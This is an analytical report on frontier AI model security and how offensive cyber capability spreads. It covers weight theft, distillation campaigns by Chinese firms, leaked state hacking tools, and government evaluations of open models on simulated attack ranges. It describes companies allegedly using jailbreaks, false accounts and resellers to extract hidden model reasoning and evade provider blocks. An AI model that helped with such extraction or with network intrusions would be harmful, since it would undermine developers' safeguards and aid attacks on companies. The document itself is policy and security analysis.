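Laboratories have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, so outsiders cannot place them on the scale with much confidence. Anthropic made one of the clearest statements when it tightened security for its strongest models in May 2025. Its policy aimed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not state programmes that specifically target the company.

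Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a parallel five-level scale for protecting training methods. In 2026 they judged that most frontier developers may already follow the lower-level practices, and that an ordinary company could probably reach level 3. Levels 4 and 5 would involve isolated rooms, government-style vetting and limits on travel, and might need help from the state. An older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most laboratories at level 2 or 3 for their weights and estimated that level 5 might take five years of research. If so, some were not secure even against organised crime, because level 2 is meant to stop only opportunists.

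Researchers have made some progress on level 5 since 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design meant to protect finished models from the most advanced states, using devices that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. Its drawbacks for a commercial service include limited connectivity and software that operators cannot readily change.

Few losses are publicly known. RAND counts at least one and arguably two leaks of leading models, Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both came from copies that the developer had shared with outsiders, so neither needed a break-in. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer for allegedly stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. That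 case concerned know-how, not model weights. The short public record is weak evidence of good security, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public.

### What theft costs compared with training

RAND's budget ceilings give a rough price for stealing a model. A standard operation by a leading state group costs up to $10 million, about 2% of the cost of Grok 4's final training run. In 2024, RAND cited a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, so the same operation would have cost about an eighth of that. Unless the cost of breaking in has risen as fast as the cost of training, theft has become cheaper relative to training. The extra cost to a state may be lower still, because it can reuse the trained staff, listening posts and zero-days it already has.

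To steal a model from a laboratory with strong (level 5) defences, a state would need an operation of the highest class, with about a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion. The upper figure is twice the cost of Grok 4's final training run, though still less than the cost of the research programme behind a frontier model. China might then prefer to spend the money on training its own model. Russia or Iran would have less choice because they lack chips.

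A stolen model also goes out of date, so its new owner can run it at once but has to steal again to keep up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast this with stolen training methods, which a developer can apply to successive generations of models if it has the chips, data and engineers. China has all of these, so the methods may be worth more to it than any single set of weights. North Korea would probably get more from the weights, though a thief who cannot use a method can still sell it.

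### Distillation and the accusation of September 2026

Distillation, the other shortcut, doesn't require a break-in. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) shows how common it has become, based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve a model that Alibaba had already trained. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is appealing because a Chinese team pays for an expensive answer once and can then train on it as often as it likes.

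In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling US models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies listed which US models each company had targeted. Their claims included that Moonshot had drawn millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT, and that Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. They also said that DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of data it had obtained through malicious distillation.

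The agencies alleged that the companies hid the traffic by opening accounts under false pretences, sending requests through resellers that strip out identifying details, and switching to another route when a provider blocked one. The companies also allegedly used jailbreaks to make a model write out the reasoning behind an answer, which providers normally hide and which is better training material than the answer alone. Little of this requires a state. A criminal group could open false accounts too, but it would still need a capable model to train and the engineers to train it.

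The agencies were cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but don't instruct companies to distil American models. The case against the companies is therefore much more specific than any against the Chinese state.

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique. According to a US official, they said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use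 of their models' outputs to build competing models.

### How much of China's progress it explains

The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, in a passage CyberScoop quotes. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called theft through distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, in a remark Just Security quotes.

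All of these people have a stake in the answer or speak for someone who does, and none of them has published a measurement. The US accusation details how much the companies extracted, but the number of tokens a company collected doesn't show how much those tokens improved its model. Independent evidence supports the other factors. Chinese laboratories have published many of their methods, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's efficiency at least partly to algorithmic innovations, among which they include distillation. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models, which they would be unlikely to do if those models were only poor copies of their own.

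If distillation is the main cause of China's progress, the gap with US models should widen again as US companies get better at blocking it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar argument in April 2026, according to Axios, when he suggested that the abilities of distilled models may not last. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that summer, was the strongest open-weight model yet at hacking, which suggests that progress continued. But Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable, which Moonshot denied, crediting its own innovations.

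Present evidence suggests that distillation is part of the reason for Chinese companies' progress in AI. It probably saved them time and computing, but the companies that gained from it already had chips, engineers and capable models. A state without these could not expect the same result.

### Kimi K3 and the limits of distillation

K3 scores close to the leading Western models on general tests, but in joint tests AISI and CAISI found it far behind the leading US models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so if Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, it would have collected plenty of general knowledge and ordinary programming but few examples of sophisticated hacking.

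Nobody has confirmed this explanation, and it assumes that Moonshot distilled Claude, which the company denies. K3 could also be weak at hacking because Moonshot had less computing power or put less effort into those skills. K3 fits a pattern that may have several causes, since Chinese models have trailed US ones on cyber tests since at least early 2025. A better test would compare K3 with US models in several fields, to see whether it is weak mainly where Anthropic's filters block answers.

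If the hypothesis is correct, a state that distilled a model through a public service would get the abilities that the developer lets customers use, but much less of what its filters hold back. A state that stole the weights would get everything, because the filters stay on the developer's servers. Distillation would therefore be a poor way to copy the hacking abilities of a model like Mythos, and an intelligence agency that wanted them would have more reason to try to steal the weights.

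### What states change

Some governments could get frontier AI despite the cost of training it, so that cost should not reassure anyone whose main worry is a hostile government. China can train models close to the frontier, and several other governments have hackers good enough to threaten a laboratory that is secure only against criminals.

The narrower claim, that criminal groups cannot pay for training, still holds. China's ability to train a model doesn't give a ransomware group access to one. Criminals would benefit only if the state or a company within it published the model, sold access to it, lost control of it or gave it to people it works with.

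A government that had stolen a model would have reasons not to do any of these. Sharing the weights would make the victim more likely to discover the theft. Criminals might use the model to attack banks and hospitals in the government's own country. They would also probably use it carelessly, exposing zero-days that defenders could then fix and spies could no longer use. These reasons are weaker for a company that publishes its weights to win customers, or for a government that already hires criminals to attack its rivals.

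## How capabilities pass from states to criminals

The fourth premise of the cost argument is that those who can pay for a frontier model will not pass it on. No government is publicly confirmed to have lost or shared such a model, so the closest evidence comes from the hacking tools that governments build and buy. Like frontier models, these tools take money and rare skill to make but almost none of either to copy, and criminals have obtained them more than once.

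### A leak: EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote EternalBlue for its own use. EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. An attacker who sent specially built messages to that service could run a program on someone else's computer without the user clicking on anything, so malware that used EternalBlue could spread from machine to machine by itself.

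On 14 April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue along with other stolen NSA tools. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many users had not been able to update their systems, according to Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017). Before the best-known attack began, attackers had already used one of the leaked tools to infect more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries.

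That attack, WannaCry, came on 12 May, four weeks after the leak. It locked the files on each computer it reached and demanded payment in bitcoin. *Tally of losses from WannaCry cyber attack reaches $1 billion* (Johnson, 2017) reports that it hit 200,000 to 300,000 computers and cites a security company's estimate that the damage passed $1 billion in four days. Later estimates go as high as $8 billion. The victims included 48 hospitals and clinics of Britain's National Health Service.

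NotPetya, which followed in June, looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. Global Initiative reports that it affected more than 100 countries and did at least $10 billion of damage. IBTimes UK's *Shadow Brokers EternalPulsar malware* lists both attacks as uses of the leaked NSA tools. The leak accounts for only part of NotPetya's damage, because the malware also spread by stealing passwords and first got into many companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software.

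Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed the US government for stockpiling software flaws it could not keep secret. In a blog post that Fortune (2017) quotes, he wrote that government exploits had leaked "repeatedly". Microsoft had an interest in blaming the government, since the flaw was in its own product, but the CIA had also recently lost hacking tools.

The attackers behind WannaCry and NotPetya were probably states, which weakens both cases as evidence against premise 4. The encyclopedia article *WannaCry ransomware attack* names a North Korean group as the suspected author and records the indictment of two North Koreans. NotPetya is widely attributed to a unit of the Russian military. In both cases, one state seems to have acquired another state's tool.

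A better example of criminal use is Adylkuzz, malware that secretly used infected computers to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. Techyes reports that the security company Proofpoint found that Adylkuzz began using EternalBlue between 24 April and 2 May, within three weeks of the leak. EternalBlue was one of the most powerful exploits ever published. Adylkuzz may have reached hundreds of thousands of machines, but its known earnings were only about $43,000.

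### Second-hand exploit kits

Some tools spread through sales. Several companies develop spyware and sell it mainly to governments, but Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) warns that such tools are increasingly for sale on the open market.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows one iPhone hacking kit through three sets of users in less than a year. Coruna combined 23 exploits into five complete ways of taking over a phone, and it worked on Apple software released between September 2019 and December 2023. In February 2025, Google found a surveillance company's customer using parts of it. That summer, suspected Russian spies hid the same code on Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only selected visitors from one area.

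By the end of the year, a profit-seeking group operating from China had put the full Coruna kit on a very large number of fake websites, mostly about finance. The sites attacked any vulnerable iPhone that opened them, in any location. The group used the kit to install a program that searched the phone for bank details and the phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets. The program could also steal from 18 wallet apps.

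Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands, but it suspects an active market in "second hand" zero-days. Apple had patched all of the flaws by the time Google saw Coruna in use, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026), so the kit worked only on phones that people had not updated. This may partly explain why it spread, since a spy agency loses less by parting with an exploit once a patch has reduced its value, while a thief can still make money from people who update late. Two weeks later, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a report on DarkSword, another iPhone kit that several groups had adopted.

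An insider can also sell tools without the owner's knowledge. In October 2025, Peter Williams, a former manager at a US defence contractor, pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components of hacking tools and selling them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. The contractor had meant to sell them only to the US government and its close allies.

### Hackers with two employers

Some hackers work for both a government and themselves. In March 2017, US prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, over a break-in at Yahoo that exposed at least 500 million accounts. The prosecutors alleged that the officers had worked with Alexsey Belan, a criminal hacker already wanted in the United States for other crimes. Instead of arresting him, the officers allegedly told him how the FSB identifies criminal hackers, which would have helped him avoid capture. Belan allegedly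 also used his access to Yahoo for personal profit, searching people's email for credit card and gift card numbers.

Tools can pass from states to criminals in the same way. The security company FireEye reported in 2019 that a Chinese group it called APT41 spied for the state and also attacked video-game companies, apparently for its members' own gain. In its private work, the group used malware that FireEye normally saw only in espionage.

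A government that gave such hackers access to a frontier model would have more control than one that gave them malware, because it could keep the weights on its own servers and record every request. A hacker who used the model for private theft would then leave evidence. The government might not act on it, though, because some governments tolerate private theft as a cheap way to pay their hackers.

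Other governments leave criminals alone without giving them tools. Chatham House names Russia in particular among the countries that host or tolerate major cybercrime operations, and doubts that such countries will fully cooperate with the UN cybercrime convention that states met to sign in Hanoi in October 2025. Shelter lets a gang keep servers, staff and savings in one place for years, which makes it easier to run a model that someone else has published or stolen.

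### North Korea's thefts

North Korea doesn't fit the cost argument's division between states and criminals. Around 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.36 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* reports that most of it left within about 20 minutes. Two days later, the FBI said that North Korea "was responsible" (quoted in Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). It blamed TraderTraitor, the group it also holds responsible for the 2025 Bybit theft. President Trump was more cautious that day, telling Fox Business that "we don't know if it's North Korea".

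TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, attributes $7.4 billion of thefts to North Korea in 2026 up to the end of October, and $12.8 billion since 2017. By its count, the country's share of money stolen in cryptocurrency hacks rose from 7% in 2020 to 85% in 2026. Chainalysis's estimate is somewhat higher, at more than $13 billion since 2021 alone, according to *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). The average loss per attack has grown from about $51 million in 2021 to $186 million in 2026, according to *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026).

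The Binance theft was worth about five times what all ransomware groups took in their record year, and Lee puts it at 22% of North Korea's economic output in 2025. North Korea will keep much less than it took. TRM Labs found that companies and other bodies had frozen nearly $2.7 billion, and that the thieves still held $2.4 billion in currencies nobody can freeze. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor also tends to pass its takings straight to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. Still, $2.4 billion is almost five times the cost of Grok 4's final training run, so a lack of chips rather than money keeps North Korea from training a frontier model.

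North Korea's TraderTraitor steals for profit and has a government's resources. It is an exception to the cost argument, which depends on profit-seeking thieves being too poor to build frontier AI and on those who can build it having other aims. Lee reports that North Korea selects pupils who are good at mathematics and science and trains them in hacking for three to five years, an investment that few gangs could make. If North Korea obtained a frontier model, it could use the model to rob banks without first passing it on to criminals.

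North Korea is unusual, though. Sanctions have cut it off from most lawful trade, so it has more to gain from theft and less to lose than almost any other government. Its dealings with Chinese launderers link it to organised crime, but it is only known to pass them stolen cryptocurrency. There is no public sign that it gives them its hacking tools.

### Beijing's policy on open weights

A government can also help criminals without meaning to, by allowing a company to publish a strong model's weights. This matters most in China, whose companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

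Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and so must have found the risk acceptable. Beijing had several reasons to accept it. Open models win Chinese companies attention, investors and staff, and put pressure on US developers' prices. They also help Chinese companies cope with the chip shortage, because a company that publishes its weights doesn't need enough chips to serve every user itself. In a speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source", but also to keep AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two, and that a cyber threat to China's own interests could lead it to favour control.

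Chinese officials were already discussing limits. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from early July, describes meetings between the commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to their most advanced models, including open ones. Officials also raised the idea of making it an offence under the national security law to leak or steal AI technology. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed sorting AI into tiers, requiring only a simple filing for basic open-source tools and banning publication of the most sensitive frontier models.

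The rules Beijing proposed on 16 October are much milder for open models. They would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. According to *Commerce ministry explains revision of the export catalogue*, a Chinese-language report by Xie and Huang (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua, China would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict the export of AI technology for discovering software flaws. The ministry's stated reason was that "non-state actors" or other malicious groups might get hold of such technology and use it against government, military or infrastructure systems. Chinese officials evidently don't believe that cost alone will keep the technology from these groups.

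But the draft promises automatic licences for publishing AI technology as open source. The ministry said companies would in practice get these as soon as they applied. The draft excludes technology that is already public, and it wouldn't treat selling access to a model over the internet as an export. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, which few companies would want to publish anyway.

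Companies already have to register before they export a listed technology. Within a week of the announcement, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could now release models openly and license them abroad (ChinaTechNews.com, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). Neither company had confirmed this.

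The draft therefore seems aimed at specialised hacking tools more than at general models. This is a weakness, because a general model such as Claude Mythos can also be very good at hacking. Registration would at least let officials see what a company was about to publish and tighten the rules for later releases.

Open release is the strongest evidence against premise 4 because it has already given criminals capable general-purpose models, lawfully and for free. Leaks, resale and moonlighting have given them exploits, and might one day give them a frontier model.

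### How a model differs from an exploit

Exploits are an imperfect guide to what will happen to secret models, partly because attackers have to send an exploit to the victim's device, where somebody may capture it. Google recovered Coruna from websites that were using it to attack people. Symantec, a security company, reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used versions of NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them, and suggested that the group might have copied them from captured attack traffic. A government that hacks with a frontier model, however, can keep the weights to itself and send its victims only what the model produces.

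Weights are also harder to move and run than an exploit like EternalBlue, which an ordinary computer can launch. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. That would stop a small gang from buying its own machines, though it could still rent some. A leading ransomware group could afford to buy them.

The NSA lost its EternalBlue exploit despite having strong reasons to guard it. A government could lose a valuable AI model too, though it would probably guard a single model more closely than one exploit among many.

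If a strong model did leak, the harm could last much longer than the harm from EternalBlue. Microsoft's patch stopped EternalBlue from working on every computer that had it, so attackers had fewer targets as people updated, although millions of machines were still vulnerable at the end of 2018. A leaked model can't be patched in the same way, because when a software maker fixes one flaw, whoever holds the weights can use the model to look for another. The model would lose value only gradually, as defenders used newer models to find the same flaws first.

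### Why a government might keep its best model

The damage from EternalBlue supports the fear that criminals with a government's model might attack targets the government wants to protect. The WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue, an American tool, and disrupted hospitals in Britain, a close US ally. It hit Russia harder than any other country, even though Russia is often accused of sheltering ransomware criminals.

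A government that let a strong model reach criminals would also risk giving it to its rivals. Any gang with the weights could sell them, and a foreign intelligence service would want to buy them. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. If China built an equally good model, it would gain most by keeping it secret, at least until others caught up.

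A government could also help a gang it favours without giving up the weights. It could run the model itself and hand over a working exploit, or a list of the flaws in a particular company's network. The gang would have to come back for each new job, which would suit a government that wanted to control it. Premise 4 would still be true of the model, but the gang could use the model's output to attack the company.

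## The case that criminals only need to wait

Criminals don't need a government to leak, sell or lend them a frontier model if a company will publish one of similar ability a few months later. Several security writers conclude that the cost of building a model is the wrong thing to measure. They reject premise 2, that anyone who wants a frontier model has to train it, but don't dispute premise 3.

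### Why some writers set the cost of building aside

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model. Uren cites a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two closed models from late 2025. Uren thinks the same person could have automated the work just as well by June 2026 with the open model Qwen 3.6. Uren calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on securing computer systems instead.

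The claim about Qwen is based on Uren's judgement rather than a test. Uren also accepted that attackers could not yet tell an open model to run a whole campaign by itself. At that point, open models mainly sped up the work of people who already knew how to hack.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that criminals might prefer an open model even when a closed one is better, because the developer of a closed model keeps logs that could later expose an attacker's methods and targets. Saxe argues that GLM-5.2 freed attackers from that risk, because they can run it privately on eight H200s (Nvidia chips with more memory than the H100). Saxe expects a black market in hosted open models to develop alongside the existing ones for malware and stolen passwords.

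Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks publishing the strongest models would create a problem for governments too. Most plans for AI safety assume that a few companies control these models and can block users or filter requests. Clark writes in *Import AI 465* that publishing a model as strong as Kimi K3 would "completely change this". Anthropic sells closed models, so Clark has a commercial interest in this argument, but Saxe and Uren, who oppose tight restrictions on closed models, make much the same point.

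How long criminals would have to wait for a model with a given level of ability depends on whether they plan to train it themselves or download it. A group that wanted to train its own would have to wait until the cost of reaching that level fell far enough for the group to afford it. If the group were content to download a model, the wait would last until some developer published the weights of one at that level.

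### The training clock

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper because chips do more computation per dollar and better methods need less computation. In image recognition, for example, training a model to correctly label 93% of the pictures in a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

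They describe a model's performance *p* as a function of the money invested in computing for its training, *p = f(i)*, and assume that the same investment buys more performance each year. The investment needed for a fixed performance therefore falls, so more people can afford it, which they call the access effect. Those who could already afford that performance can now get something better for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

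Suppose that a leading laboratory, a medium-sized company and a private individual have different yearly training budgets, none of which changes over time. The laboratory is the first to build a model with some dangerous ability. As the price falls, the company can build one too, and later the individual can. By then the laboratory has a much stronger model. This supports both hopes and fears about cost, because the dangerous ability eventually spreads to everyone, but those with less money get it later.

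A simple formula gives a sense of the timing. If training to a fixed ability costs *C* today and the cost halves every *h* months, then after *t* months:

cost = C × 2^(−t/h)

The cost has to halve about 6.6 times to fall from $1 billion, which no ordinary gang could pay, to $10 million, which a successful ransomware group might be able to pay. That takes about 53 months if the cost halves every eight months, and about 27 months if it halves every four.

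RAND reports that better training methods halved the computing needed for a fixed ability every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Most later estimates are faster. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used 179 models' scores on 38 tests to put the models on a single scale of ability. To measure how much ability extra computing adds on its own, they compared models within three Llama families, each of which Meta had trained in different sizes by the same method. They attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods, and estimated that the computing needed for a fixed ability falls about sixfold a year. But the results differed widely across the three families, so their range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold one.

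*The Price of Progress* (2025) infers a threefold yearly gain less directly, from the falling price of running open models after allowing for cheaper chips. At the fast end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combines Epoch AI's figures for training compute with another index of ability. Its result depends heavily on the averaging method, and its author forecast a gain of about twentyfold for the following year.

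| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | Halving time | From $1 billion to $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 50 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 31 months |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 2.9 months | 19 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 2 months | 13 months |

These figures don't account for chips getting cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that the work AI chips did per dollar doubled about every two years. Adding that trend to the central estimate from Ho and colleagues shortens the halving time to just under four months, so the 27-month case is reasonable, though still only a rough guide. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds that the computing needed falls severalfold each year, but warns against trusting the specific numbers.

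These averages may also overstate how much small builders gain. Earlier research had credited better methods with a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed the main improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed. Even after adding estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at that scale. Most of the remainder came from changes that help more as the computing budget grows, above all the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

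The paper concludes that progress in methods has favoured builders with a lot of computing power. Its experiments used tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and a $10 million training run would be far larger. The finding probably matters more for hobbyists than for a rich criminal group, but it makes the shortest waits in the table less believable for both.

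### Why leaders keep their lead

A gang that waited 53 months for training to become affordable would have an ability more than four years old. Bengio and colleagues report that the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the leading developers would be using more than a thousand times as much computing after 53 months as when the gang started waiting, and about 35 times as much after 27 months. Pilz and colleagues expect the lead to widen for this reason, and because the biggest developers hire the best researchers and keep their methods secret.

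A lead in AI matters less for tasks on which performance can barely improve. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving almost no room for better models to improve on it. Some criminal tasks may be similar. A model that can break into a poorly maintained office network is good enough for a gang that attacks only such networks, however strong the newest model is.

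Other tasks are contests, in which the stronger side wins even if its advantage is small. Pilz and colleagues give financial trading as an example, and breaking into a well-defended bank may be another, since the bank can use a newer model than the thieves. An older model would therefore be most useful against victims who don't defend themselves with newer ones.

Premise 3 holds only temporarily, because the price of training a model to any fixed level of ability keeps falling. That price will probably come within reach of the richest criminal groups in two to five years, although they would still have to find the chips and the staff. Developers have released the weights of comparable models long before training became that cheap.

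### The release clock in July 2026

AISI has the best measurements of how long open models take to match closed ones at hacking. In the July 2026 study that also estimated running costs, it compared new open models with older closed ones to find the age gap at which they performed equally well.

AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, each requiring one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. A technically minded person with little security experience could do 18 of them, 25 needed one to three years in the field, 19 needed three to ten years and eight needed more. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

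The study also used "The Last Ones", a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for measuring attack skills. It imitates a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The attacker starts with a foothold inside and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new.

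AISI estimated an overall capability lag of four to seven months. It gives more weight to the short tasks because it has many more of them than ranges. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and someone who rented chips to run an open model privately would pay a different amount.

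Two things could make the lag look longer than it is. AISI did not tune its test set-up for each open model, and it believes it slightly underestimated them as a result. It also stopped every attempt on the range after 100 million tokens, which may disadvantage a model that tends to work at length. The lag could also be longer than it looks, because the study covered no model as good as Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which had just made some of the largest advances AISI had ever seen. AISI said its result did not show whether open models would repeat those advances.

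### Kimi K3

According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), no model had completed the cyber range The Last Ones before Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, succeeded in one of ten. By that measure, the best open model was about three months behind Mythos Preview.

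The average results show a larger gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 typically reached step 17 of 32, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but well short of the best US models at 28.5. By then, the two most capable US models were completing the whole attack in six and seven out of ten attempts. The difference may not matter to a criminal who can tolerate nine failures, but each failed attempt gives a real victim a chance to notice the attack.

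K3 was further behind at writing exploits. The institutes gave it 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs in web pages, and scored how far it got towards taking control. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 never reached the final stage, where an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The best US models reached it for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

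The institutes had switched off the outer safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability. That is the right way to compare capabilities, but criminals can't normally buy those versions. A gang choosing between K3 and a US model that refuses or reports its requests might get more help from K3, even though K3 is weaker.

The security company Irregular tested a copy of K3 on its own servers and found a similar pattern, which it reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model could solve any of the multi-stage attacks in one test set. Closed models began solving them in early 2026, and K3 was the first open model to solve any. K3 solved nothing in a harder set that requires finding new flaws in real software. Irregular thinks K3 has most of the knowledge it needs and falls short mainly in reliability over long tasks.

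### Kimi K3.1 Pro

K3's successor closed some of the gap. Moonshot trained K3 further to make K3.1 Pro and began selling access on 23 October, promising to publish the weights by 4 November. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on a widely used index of general ability, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and two other leading closed models at 53. AISI's private ranges are better evidence about hacking, because developers can tune a model to score highly on well-known tests, and Clark suspected Moonshot of doing so with K3.

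On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared K3.1 Pro with the closed frontier of June 2026 on three new cyber ranges. The first, Doing Life, simulates a small company network with ordinary protection. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close but never succeeded.

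K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify or trick it. Each successful attack cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 in total for each success on the first version and $420 on the harder one, which is still very little compared with a typical ransom.

The ranges were better protected than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every machine in Doing Life ran live antivirus software. In the harder version, the models started outside the network with no passwords and only a vulnerable website to attack. AISI had deliberately left a way through both.

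Mythos 5 came out about four and a half months before K3.1 Pro, so the lag was still within the span AISI had measured in July. But in June the best open model stalled about a third of the way through The Last Ones, and by November anyone could download one that could sometimes take over a company network with up-to-date antivirus. Uren had told governments to prepare for everyone having a model at the level of Mythos 5. Although the hardware needed to run it does not fit on a desk, an open model reached that level on these cyber ranges within five months.

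AISI's evidence has several gaps:

- Ten attempts are too few to separate the two models. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.
- Nobody was defending the networks, and a model lost nothing by setting off an alarm. Security staff at a real company might stop an attack that took hours.
- AISI did not test exploit writing this time, so K3.1 Pro may still be weak where K3 was weakest.
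- Neither model could take over Zero Energy, the hardest range, which has no known way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, two newer closed models from OpenAI, both did.

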